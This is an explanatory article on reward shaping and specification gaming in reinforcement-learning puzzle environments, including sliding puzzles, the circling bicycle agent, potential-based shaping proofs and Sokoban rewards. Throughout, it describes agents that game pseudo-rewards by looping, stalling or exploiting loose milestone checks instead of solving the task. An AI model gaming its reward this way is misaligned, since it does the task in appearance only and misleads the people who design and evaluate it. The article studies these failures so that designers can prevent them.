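# Intermediate pseudo-rewards and specification gaming in puzzle environments

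## Why puzzle-solving agents are given rewards for partial progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that starts out making random moves may never solve a puzzle, so if it is rewarded only for solving it, it may never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for moves that seem to bring the solution nearer. These guide learning but are not part of the task. They often work, but sometimes the agent learns to collect them without solving the puzzle.

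### A sliding puzzle as a learning problem

The 3×3 sliding puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides an adjacent tile into the gap, and the aim is to reach the arrangement 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 8 _, where the slashes separate rows and the underscore marks the gap. A *state* is a complete description of the board, here the position of every tile. States one move apart are *neighbours*. Each state has two, three or four neighbours, depending on whether the gap is in a corner, at an edge or in the middle. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing a move in each state, and the rule may involve chance. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts from a scrambled board and ends at the solution or a cut-off.

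The agent learns to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards given less weight. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets these weights. A reward on the third move from now is multiplied by γ², and one on the twenty-third by γ²². If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle adds 0.81 to the return in the first case and about 0.10 in the second. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

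Discounting gives an agent an incentive to finish quickly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, has an exercise about a robot that earns +1 for escaping a maze and zero at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. Every escape earns +1 however long it takes, so a robot that always eventually escapes already gets the highest possible return.

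### How often random play finds the solution

Legal moves can reach only half of the arrangements of a 3×3 sliding puzzle, or 181,440 states. If an untrained agent picks one of the four directions at random at each step, and a push against the wall does nothing, it is as likely to move from one state to a neighbour as to move back. In the long run it therefore spends equal time in every state, including one step in 181,440 in the solved state. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on this puzzle, cuts episodes off at 1,000 steps. An agent moving at random from a random start would reach the solution in at most about one episode in 180.

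A one-in-180 chance is poor but not hopeless. The chance is far lower on the 4×4 board, which has roughly ten trillion states. An agent making a million random moves a second would spend about one step in the solved state every four months.

A reward like this, zero almost everywhere, is called a *sparse reward*. In *PUZZLES*, Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) faced this problem across 40 logic puzzles, with a reward only at the end of each episode. They point out that an agent cannot improve if its initial random policy never receives a reward, so they shrank the puzzles until random play could solve most of them. The sliding puzzle went from its usual 4×4 board to a 2×2 board, which has twelve states arranged in a ring. On the smaller board, random play took 54 steps on average (a simple calculation gives 52), and agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, took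 3.

The algorithms learn well enough once they reach the reward by chance, but their performance dropped sharply on slightly larger boards. In Netslide, the player slides whole rows and columns to reassemble a network. DreamerV3, the strongest algorithm in the main comparison, solved every 2×3 board but only 22% of the 3×3 boards. PPO solved 9% of the 3×3 boards, no better than random play.

### Paying for progress

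*Reward shaping* means adding pseudo-rewards during training to the *task reward*, which defines success. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) traces the idea to animal training, where a trainer rewards behaviour that brings the animal closer to performing the trick.

One common design bases the reward on a measured distance from the solution. De Oliveira and colleagues add up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place (the Manhattan distance) and scale the total. The agent loses that scaled amount at every legal move, loses 1 for an illegal move and gains 1 for solving the puzzle. With this reward, some of their agents mastered the boards they trained on. *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) takes a similar approach to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The reward depends on the distance between a target state and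 the state that the agent's plan reached.

The other common design rewards the agent for *milestones*, intermediate achievements such as completing the top row or picking up a key. Distances and milestones are both *proxy rewards*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer wants.

Not everyone thinks designers should reward partial progress. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, and never for taking pieces or controlling the centre, since it might find a way to take pieces while losing the game. According to the chapter, the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Knowledge about how belongs in the agent's starting policy or in its initial estimates of how good each state is. *Approximately Optimal Search on a Higher-dimensional Sliding Puzzle* (2024) raises a more practical objection,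 that nobody can tell whether a move in a sliding puzzle helped until the search is over.

These objections are sound, but heeding them does not help an agent reach its first win. Estermann and colleagues followed something close to the textbook's advice, and several of their puzzles were too hard for every algorithm they tried. They suggest intermediate rewards as a possible remedy, and their software lets users add them. Designers generally shape rewards because agents often learn nothing when rewarded only for solving the puzzle, and they accept the known hazard of doing so.

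### Why puzzles suit the study of that hazard

The hazard is *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward as specified without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. For someone testing a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole is evidence that the algorithm works, but for someone who wants the task done, it is a problem.

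A program can settle whether an agent solved a puzzle by comparing the final board with the solution, whereas in most real tasks people can argue about whether the agent did what the designer wanted. A researcher can therefore track pseudo-rewards and solved boards separately and see at once if the two diverge.

Puzzles also make it easy to build a misleading measure of progress. Manhattan distance happens to equal the number of moves left on the 2×2 board, but not always on the 3×3 board. In the position 2 1 3 / 5 4 6 / 7 8 _, four tiles are each one square from home, so the distance is 4. But the only tiles that can move are 6 and 8, which are already in place, so every solution has to begin by increasing the distance. Solving it takes at least eight moves, because two pairs of tiles must get past each other. In the position 2 3 _ / 1 4 5 / 7 8 6, six tiles are each one square from home.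 Its distance of 6 makes it look further from solved than the first position, but it can be solved in six moves.

Whether moves can be undone also matters. In a sliding puzzle they always can, so an agent can repeat the same positions for as long as the episode lasts. Other puzzles have *dead ends*, states from which they can't be solved. Estermann and colleagues name Pegs and Minesweeper as two of the few puzzles in their collection that can end in failure. In Pegs, the player removes pegs by jumping others over them, and wins when only one remains. A score based on pegs removed would count every jump as progress and be nearly full when two pegs are stranded on opposite sides of the board, even though the puzzle can no longer be solved.

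### Three ways a pseudo-reward goes wrong

An agent can collect a reward for partial progress repeatedly. Suppose the designer of a sliding-tile puzzle gives a reward of 1 whenever a tile enters its home square and 10 for solving the puzzle, which ends the episode. If the board is at 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 _ 8, sliding the 8 home solves the puzzle and earns 11. The agent could instead keep sliding the 7 out of place and back again, earning 1 every second move. If nothing else ends the episode and the discount factor γ is 0.99, doing this forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or about 50, so the agent does better by never solving the puzzle.

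A *reward cycle* is a sequence of moves that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They also note that shaping can change the optimal policy if it is not *potential-based*. A potential-based pseudo-reward subtracts reward when the agent loses ground as well as adding it when the agent gains ground.

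Rewards for partial progress can lead an agent to stall or take a detour. If the agent is rewarded at every step for each tile in place, and solving the puzzle ends the episode, an agent with seven tiles in place may earn more by staying near the solution than by reaching it. Penalties can also encourage stalling. Suppose moves that increase the measured distance to the goal are penalized but pushes against the wall are not. An agent at 2 1 3 / 5 4 6 / 7 8 _ can then avoid every penalty by pushing against the wall until time runs out, and this is its best choice if the penalties on the way to the solution outweigh the discounted reward for solving the puzzle. (De Oliveira and colleagues' penalty of 1 for an illegal move discourages this.) A one-time bonus for finishing the left column can cause a milder problem, leading the agent to finish that column first when the shortest solution would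 not, so that it solves the puzzle late.

A milestone's test can accept a state the designer did not intend, because the test is code that checks some features of the board and ignores others. Suppose the designer wants to reward completed rows and writes a check that each row contains the right tiles. The position 2 1 3 / 5 4 6 / 7 8 _ passes in all three rows, so the agent has no row rewards left to earn, although the solution is still at least eight moves away. Krakovna and colleagues observe more generally that it is easy to leave out one of the conditions that define the intended outcome, and that the resulting specification is too broad and may be easier to satisfy in some degenerate way. Preventing repeat rewards does not fix this, because the agent only needs to collect each reward once.

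### A changed optimum or a learning failure

The agent that shuffles the 7 in and out could be doing so for either of two reasons, and its behaviour on the board would look the same. With γ at 0.99, shuffling is worth about 50 and solving is worth 11, so the agent has found the better policy under the reward it was given, and the reward is wrong. This is a *changed optimum*: the pseudo-reward has made some policy other than the intended one the best. With γ at 0.9, distant rewards count for less, so endless shuffling is worth only about 4.7, while solving is still worth 11. If the agent shuffles anyway, this is a *learning failure*, because the intended policy is the best one and the agent is collecting partial credit instead of following it.

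Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied a failure that came almost entirely from learning. Their basic reward depends only on where an episode ends. It is 1 if the agent is at the goal, and otherwise minus the agent's distance from the goal. The goal always scores highest, so an optimal policy still reaches it. But in a simple two-dimensional maze, agents trained on this reward with PPO never reached the goal in any of five runs. They learned to move along a corridor at the top of the maze and stay there. To reach the goal, an agent may first have to move away from it, and small policy changes in that direction only lower the reward. Staying in the corridor is therefore a *local optimum*, a policy that earns more than similar policies but less than the best one.

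The remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal and gives each one credit for ending far from where the other ended. The agent always learns from the attempt that finished further from the goal, but learns from the closer one only if it succeeded or the two ended near each other. As more attempts stop in the same place, stopping there earns less, while reaching the goal still earns the most. With this method, the agent found the goal in every run.

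That kind of repair would not help with a changed optimum. An agent that explores more widely is more likely to discover the shuffling trick, and further training will then only make it shuffle more reliably. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Better learning tends to cure the other fault but expose a changed optimum, so it helps to know which fault is present before trying to fix it.

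When an agent fails to solve a small puzzle, researchers can check whether the reward is at fault by comparing the discounted return of a known solution with that of the agent's behavior, both under the training reward. If the solution scores higher, the agent has missed a better option. If even the highest-scoring solution scores lower than the agent's behavior, the reward needs changing.

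## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and the rule that prevents it

The standard example of a reward cycle comes from a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, and Preben Alstrøm, who supervised her research group, wanted an agent to learn by trial and error to ride the bicycle to a destination without falling over.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task. At each step the agent receives the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they are turning. It then chooses how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only reward is a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. On average, the 40 agents each fell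 about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

A penalty for falling is enough to teach balance, because a bad rider falls often and so gets plenty of feedback. Reaching a destination is harder to learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance and drive to a goal at the same time. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), and a beginner that wobbles at random will not reach it by luck. So they added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it.

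The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides by Klassen (2016), quotes the researchers' diagnosis: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The bicycle earned reward on the half of each circle where it headed towards the goal, and lost nothing on the other half. If the reward was proportional to the ground gained, each circle with a radius of 20 metres earned credit for 40 metres of progress, and 25 laps would earn as much as the whole trip to the goal.

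Later accounts of the case vary. In Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the agent gets an extra reward for balancing and circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. On that account, it would be stalling to keep collecting a steady reward. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves describe a reward for progress that the agent could collect repeatedly.

Parr's other example is a soccer robot. Goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. As with the bicycle, the robot is rewarded for progress but not penalized for losing it.

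Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined task with one neural network for balance and another for steering. Their diagnosis also suggests a more general fix, which is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. The penalty must be large enough that circling no longer earns a net reward, but if it is too large, the agent may avoid a detour that it needs to make.

### The right charge for going back

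Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the required penalty in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A small example adapted from Klassen's slides shows how their answer works. Four states, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, followed by the goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

With this task reward alone, walking from A to the goal is worth −1 − 0.99 − 0.98 + 9.70, or about 6.7. Moving back and forth between A and B forever gives a reward of −1 at every step and is worth −100, so the agent should walk to the goal.

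Now the designer adds 3 for each forward move between the four states. A forward move then gives a net reward of 2, while a backward move still gives −1. Walking to the goal yields a total discounted reward of 2 + 1.98 + 1.96 + 9.70, or about 15.6. A lap from A to B and back yields 2 − 0.99 = 1.01, and each lap counts for 0.9801 times as much as the one before. Lapping forever therefore yields 1.01/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.8, so walking to the goal is no longer optimal. The agent does better still by walking up to D and then moving back and forth between C and D, which yields about 53.7.

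The repair starts by giving each state a number, its *potential* Φ. Here Φ is 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C, 9 at D and 0 at the goal. The pseudo-reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving from A to B gives a pseudo-reward of 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97, and moving back gives 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3. The second pseudo-reward comes one step later, so it counts for 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97 in the return, and the two cancel exactly. The pseudo-rewards therefore add nothing to the return, however many laps the agent completes.

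On the walk to the goal, the agent collects 2.97, 2.94 and 2.91, then loses 9 on entering the goal. After discounting, these amounts also sum to zero, so both policies have the same value as they did under the original reward.

| Reward | Walk to the goal | Move between A and B for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 6.7 | −100 |
| Plus 3 for each forward move | 15.6 | 50.8 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 6.7 | −100 |

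The agent now nets only 1 when it reaches the goal because the charge of 9 takes back credit it had already received on the way there.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent visits. The discounted pseudo-rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after N steps the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and the episode never ends, the γᴺ term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

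Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a cycle earns no shaping reward. A lap from B to C and back earns about −0.06, because B's potential is not zero. If the potentials are negative, a lap can earn a slightly positive reward. Suppose Φ is minus the number of moves to the goal, so it is −4 at A and −3 at B. A lap from A then earns about 0.08, and lapping for ever earns 4. But walking to the goal also earns 4 in pseudo-rewards, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

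### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential Φ does not have to be a good estimate of anything. The result holds for γ below 1 with bounded rewards and potentials. When γ equals 1, Klassen's statement of the result also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state and that Φ is zero there.

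The proof uses action values. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from making move a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the task reward, E averages over the states s′ that might come next, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available in s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

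Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The second Φ(s′) can sit inside the maximum because it is the same for every move a′. The two terms after R are exactly the pseudo-reward F. So if Q̂(s, a) stands for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. When γ is below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the shaped problem's optimal action values. Shaping lowers the value of every move in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best move doesn't change.

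In the row of states, moving forward from B is worth 7.81 and moving back is worth 5.67. Shaping lowers both values by 3, to 4.81 and 2.67, so the gap between them stays the same.

Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, optimal or not, so shaping lowers the policy's value from state s by Φ(s). A policy that falls just short of the optimum under the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount on the real task. This matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

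### Why other pseudo-rewards can still be harmless

Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from a positive rescaling of the rewards, the potential-based form is the only one that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. As Parr puts it, any other shaping reward changes the optimal policy in some environment. It may still do no harm in the environment at hand.

A forward bonus of 2 in the row of states is not potential-based, because retreating does not take the bonus back. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, because each lap takes two moves and the penalties for those moves offset the bonus. In this example, the bonus becomes dangerous only above about 2.2. Without a penalty for moving, however, the same bonus of 2 would make lapping for ever worth about 100, and the agent would never finish. The bonus is safe only because of the move penalty, which a designer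 might easily change later for an unrelated reason.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that earlier proofs that the rule is necessary relied on environments built by hand to make other rewards fail. He instead counts how often a policy visits each state, discounting later visits. Apart from the start, the agent has to enter a state as often as it leaves it. A pseudo-reward that adds Φ when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves therefore sums to the same constant under every policy. Other pseudo-rewards don't balance automatically, so the designer has to tune them to the environment's transition probabilities.

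A designer who knows the puzzle well can do that, and for a small puzzle can compute the optimal policy with and without the bonus. With a potential, nobody has to repeat this work each time the puzzle or its task reward changes.

### Distances and flags as potentials

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Ng and colleagues suggested a potential that approximates the value of each state, meaning the return an optimal agent would get from there, and tried this on two grid worlds.

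In the simpler one, as Klassen describes it, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Away from the walls, the random moves cancel out on average, so an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step. The expected number of steps left is therefore roughly the Manhattan distance divided by 0.8, and the potential is minus that number. On a ten-by-ten grid, the starting corner is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Ng and colleagues also tried half of this potential, a much rougher estimate.

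The other experiment is closer to a puzzle with milestones. The agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed and n is the number of subgoals already achieved, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The 5 is the total of the four flags and the goal, and including the 0.5 in effect treats the agent as halfway to the next flag or the goal. Reaching each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

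This is a potential-based milestone reward, and it works only because the state includes a record of which flags the agent has collected. A potential has to be a function of the state, so if the state were just the agent's square, the potential would be the same before and after the agent picked up a flag, and picking it up could not earn anything.

Ng and colleagues report that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Their test conditions were favourable, though, because Manhattan distance is very close to the true distance to the goal on an open grid, but not on many boards of the sliding puzzle.

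### Leaving out the discount factor

Parr notes that people sometimes reward the agent with the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Compared with the correct formula, this adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step, which gives the agent a small bonus for being in a state with high potential.

Small rewards add up when the agent can keep collecting them forever. Suppose moves in the row of states are free, and the designer doubles the potentials to 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 0 at the goal. An agent at D that enters the goal gets 10 and loses 18, for a total of −8. If the formula omits the discount factor, moving back and forth between D and C gives rewards of −6, +6, −6 and so on, for a discounted total of about −3, so the agent does better by never finishing. With the correct formula, moving back and forth totals −18, so the agent enters the goal.

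The effect of the extra term depends on the sign of the potential. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the term is a small penalty at each step that grows with distance. This gives the agent no reason to avoid the goal, although it could still change which of two solutions the agent prefers.

### Where episodes end

A potential that is not zero at the end of an episode can do more damage. When the agent stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and its value depends on where the agent stopped.

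Grześ gives an example with two exits. One gives no reward and ends in a state with a potential of 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and ends in a state with a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent takes the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed cancelling the pseudo-reward on the last move. He later found that this does not work, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends.

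For a puzzle with a single solved state and no other ending, a positive potential at the goal mostly increases the reward for solving it. Klassen's drawing gives the goal a potential of 9, which does no harm there. A positive potential at the end can cause problems in puzzles with dead ends. In Pegs, a designer might use the number of pegs removed as the potential and end the episode when no jumps are left. A board stuck with two pegs would then earn almost as much pseudo-reward as a solved one. Setting the potential to zero at both endings cancels all of that pseudo-reward, so only the task reward separates success from failure.

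Time limits are the ending that designers most easily overlook. Grześ points out that if a time limit stops the agent in some state, that state is terminal for that attempt and its potential has to be zero. The same state can keep its usual potential on another attempt where the agent only passes through it. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) also observes that the final state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return over a limited number of steps is not the same as maximising the original return.

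In the same row of states, with free moves, doubled potentials and no discounting, an agent that starts at A and waits at D until time runs out keeps 18, while one that enters the goal gets 10. Discounting makes the problem small when episodes are long. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the leftover potential, discounted back to the start of the episode, is only about 0.00004 of its full value. It matters much more when the limit is short or γ is very close to 1.

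Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. If the final potential is always zero, all attempts from the same start that miss the goal get the same return, so an agent that stopped one move from the solution scores no better than one that wandered off. An algorithm that updates its estimates after every move can still use the pseudo-rewards along the way, but one that only compares whole episodes learns nothing from them. The paper's method keeps the final potentials, which preserves the guidance but gives up the general guarantee.

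Some designers also want to revise the potential during training, as their estimates of the states improve. Bahrpeyma describes how Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to allow this. For the terms to still cancel, each pseudo-reward must use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived. Many agents store past moves and learn from them again later. If the software then updates the arrival potential of a stored move but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel.

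### Auditing a puzzle reward for cycles

Without discounting, a potential-based pseudo-reward has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a designer can test whether a pseudo-reward has this form without knowing Φ. In a puzzle where the player can get from any state to any other, a pseudo-reward is potential-based exactly when it sums to zero around every cycle.

One direction is immediate. If the pseudo-reward is a change in potential, then returning to the same state means a total change of zero.

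For the other direction, suppose every cycle sums to zero, treating moves out of the solved state as legal for this test. Let the solved state have a potential of 0. For any other state s, let Φ(s) be minus the sum of the pseudo-rewards along a route from s to the solved state. Every route gives the same value, because any two routes from s, each followed by the same way back, form cycles that sum to zero. If s and s′ are neighbouring states, the sum along a route from s through s′ is F(s, s′) plus the sum along the route from s′. So −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − Φ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

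The reward of 1 for each tile that enters its home square fails because the agent gains 1 each time it slides a tile out and back in. Subtracting 1 whenever a tile leaves home fixes this, much as designers do for boxes in Sokoban. The potential is then the number of tiles at home.

Checking that each move and its reversal sum to zero does not rule out longer loops that gain reward. Suppose that on the 2×2 board the designer gives a reward of +1 when the gap moves clockwise and −1 when it moves anticlockwise. Each move and its reversal sum to zero, but twelve clockwise moves take the agent right round the ring of states and return every tile to where it started, for a total reward of 12. The agent would keep circling, like the bicycle.

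A computer can check all the cycles without listing them. It starts at the solved state with a potential of 0 and works outwards, giving each newly reached state the potential that the connecting move requires. Then it checks that every other move is consistent with these potentials. This is a small job on the 3×3 board, which has 181,440 states and 483,840 legal moves, counting both directions. A push against the wall is a cycle of one move, so its reward must be zero. On boards too large for a full check, testing random sequences of moves that return to their starting state can reveal a fault in the reward but cannot prove that there is none.

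When a pseudo-reward fails the audit, it also matters whether the loop gains or loses reward. The distance penalty in *Sliding Puzzles Gym* fails because a move and its reversal are both penalised. This gives the agent no reason to loop, but the penalty can favour a longer solution that stays at small distances over a shorter one that does not.

Jumps in Pegs are one-way, so two sequences of jumps can lead to the same position without creating a cycle to check. If one sequence gives more pseudo-reward, the agent still has a reason to prefer it. Here the computer should work outwards from the starting position and confirm that all routes to a position give the same total. The audit also assumes that the pseudo-reward depends only on the move. A bonus for reaching a state for the first time also depends on the agent's history, so it can't be checked from board positions alone.

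If the agent will train with discounting, the designer can take the potential that the audit recovers and put γ back into the formula.

### Shaping as a set of first guesses

The theorem concerns the best policy and leaves open how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a result that explains a good deal about the speed. It applies to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values, Q(s, a), and corrects one entry after each move. The correction is proportional to an error:

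error = reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Two learners with the same sequence of experiences make the same updates if one receives potential-based pseudo-rewards and the other receives none but starts with its estimates for each state s higher by Φ(s). On the first move, the pseudo-reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error contains the same two terms because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The errors are equal, so both tables of estimates change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later move.

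The two learners also behave alike if they choose moves by comparing the estimates within a state. They can do this by always taking the best-looking move, by taking it most of the time and otherwise moving at random (ε-greedy), or by choosing better-looking moves with higher probability (soft-max). Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

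When the agent stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping amounts to giving it initial guesses about how good each state is, as Sutton and Barto recommend. In such cases, Wiewiora advises skipping the pseudo-rewards and putting the guesses directly in the table.

The best guess is the true value of each state under optimal play. In the original row of states, those values are 6.73, 7.81, 8.90 and 10. With these as potentials, the total reward is zero for every correct move and negative for every wrong one. For instance, stepping forward from C gives −1 + 0.99 × 10 − 8.90 = 0, while stepping back from B gives −2.15. The agent could play perfectly by looking only at the next reward, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the puzzle.

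A poorly chosen potential can make learning slower than no potential at all. The earlier board, 2 1 3 / 5 4 6 / 7 8 _, is an example when the potential is minus the Manhattan distance, γ is 0.99, and only solving the puzzle earns a task reward. The distance is 4, and either legal move raises it to 5, which earns a pseudo-reward of −4.95 + 4 = −0.95. Pushing against the wall leaves the distance at 4 and earns −3.96 + 4 = 0.04. A learner whose estimates all start at zero will soon prefer pushing against the wall and, apart from occasional random moves, will keep doing so. Solving the puzzle is still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, but potential-based shaping does not prevent this kind of learning failure, which Trott and colleagues also found in their maze.

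In Wiewiora's terms, the equivalent first guesses are too pessimistic. Every state starts with a negative value, although the agent can never earn less than zero. Pushing against the wall is the first action that turns out better than expected, so the agent keeps doing it. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when estimates start below their true values, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start high enough and moves are deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

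Adding a constant to the potential changes this. If Φ is 30 minus the distance, and still zero at the end of an episode, the board above starts with an estimate of 26. Each push against the wall now earns −0.26 and lowers the estimate for pushing, so the agent soon tries something else. The ranking of the states and the optimal policy stay the same, but the agent explores very differently. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) likewise reports earlier findings that an ε-greedy agent's learning speed depends on how optimistic its initial estimates are relative to the potential.

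R-max, which builds a model of its environment, responds differently. It treats every state it has not explored enough as if it led to the highest possible return. Grześ showed that only the potentials of these states affect where R-max explores. They preserve its optimism as long as they are not negative.

Most current agents use neural networks, which have no table of initial values to fill in. Adding a pseudo-reward is much easier than making a new network start with chosen values, and Wiewiora expected shaping to remain useful in continuous state spaces for a similar reason. But Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence between shaping and initial values carries over to neural networks. He also notes that theory is much more useful for determining whether shaping preserves the optimal policy than whether it makes the problem easier to learn. For an agent such as PPO on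 a 4×4 sliding puzzle, a designer can guarantee that a potential preserves the optimal policy, but has to run the training to find out whether it helps.

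## Sokoban and the Rubik's Cube: paying for pieces in place

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The level is solved when every box is on a target.

The player can push boxes but never pull them, so the puzzle has dead ends. A box in a corner stays there for good. The player can push a box along a straight wall but cannot get between the box and the wall to push it away, so the box is lost if no target lies along that wall. The game doesn't stop when this happens, and the player can keep pushing other boxes in a level that no longer has a solution.

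Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. Random moves almost never solve such a level, so they used these rewards:

- −0.1 for every step
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- +10 for finishing the level, which ends the episode

If the agent has not solved a level after 120 steps, a new level starts. The −1 penalty is meant to prevent an "artificial reward loop that would be induced by repeatedly pushing a box" on and off its target.

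Researchers still use this scheme. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) reduced the penalty per step to 0.01 and kept the other three rewards. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used that version in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where they searched an agent's network for signs of planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which also analyzes the internals of a Sokoban network, kept the original penalty of 0.1.

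### What happens without the −1

Suppose a box stands on its target in open space and the agent is just to the left of it. One step to the right pushes the box off the target. The agent then needs four steps to walk round to the far side, and a sixth step pushes the box back. The agent is now just to the right of the box and can repeat the sequence in the other direction.

Without the −1, each of these six-step laps earns 1, minus the penalty for six steps. The table gives undiscounted totals for a four-box level that the agent can solve in 40 steps, assuming that the last push earns both the +1 and the +10. In the second row, a box is already on its target when the count starts.

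| Behaviour | No −1, step charge 0.01 | No −1, step charge 0.1 | With −1, step charge 0.01 | With −1, step charge 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve in 40 steps | 13.6 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 10.0 |
| Loop for all 120 steps | 18.8 | 8.0 | −1.2 | −12.0 |
| Loop 12 times on the way, solve in 112 steps | 24.9 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 2.8 |

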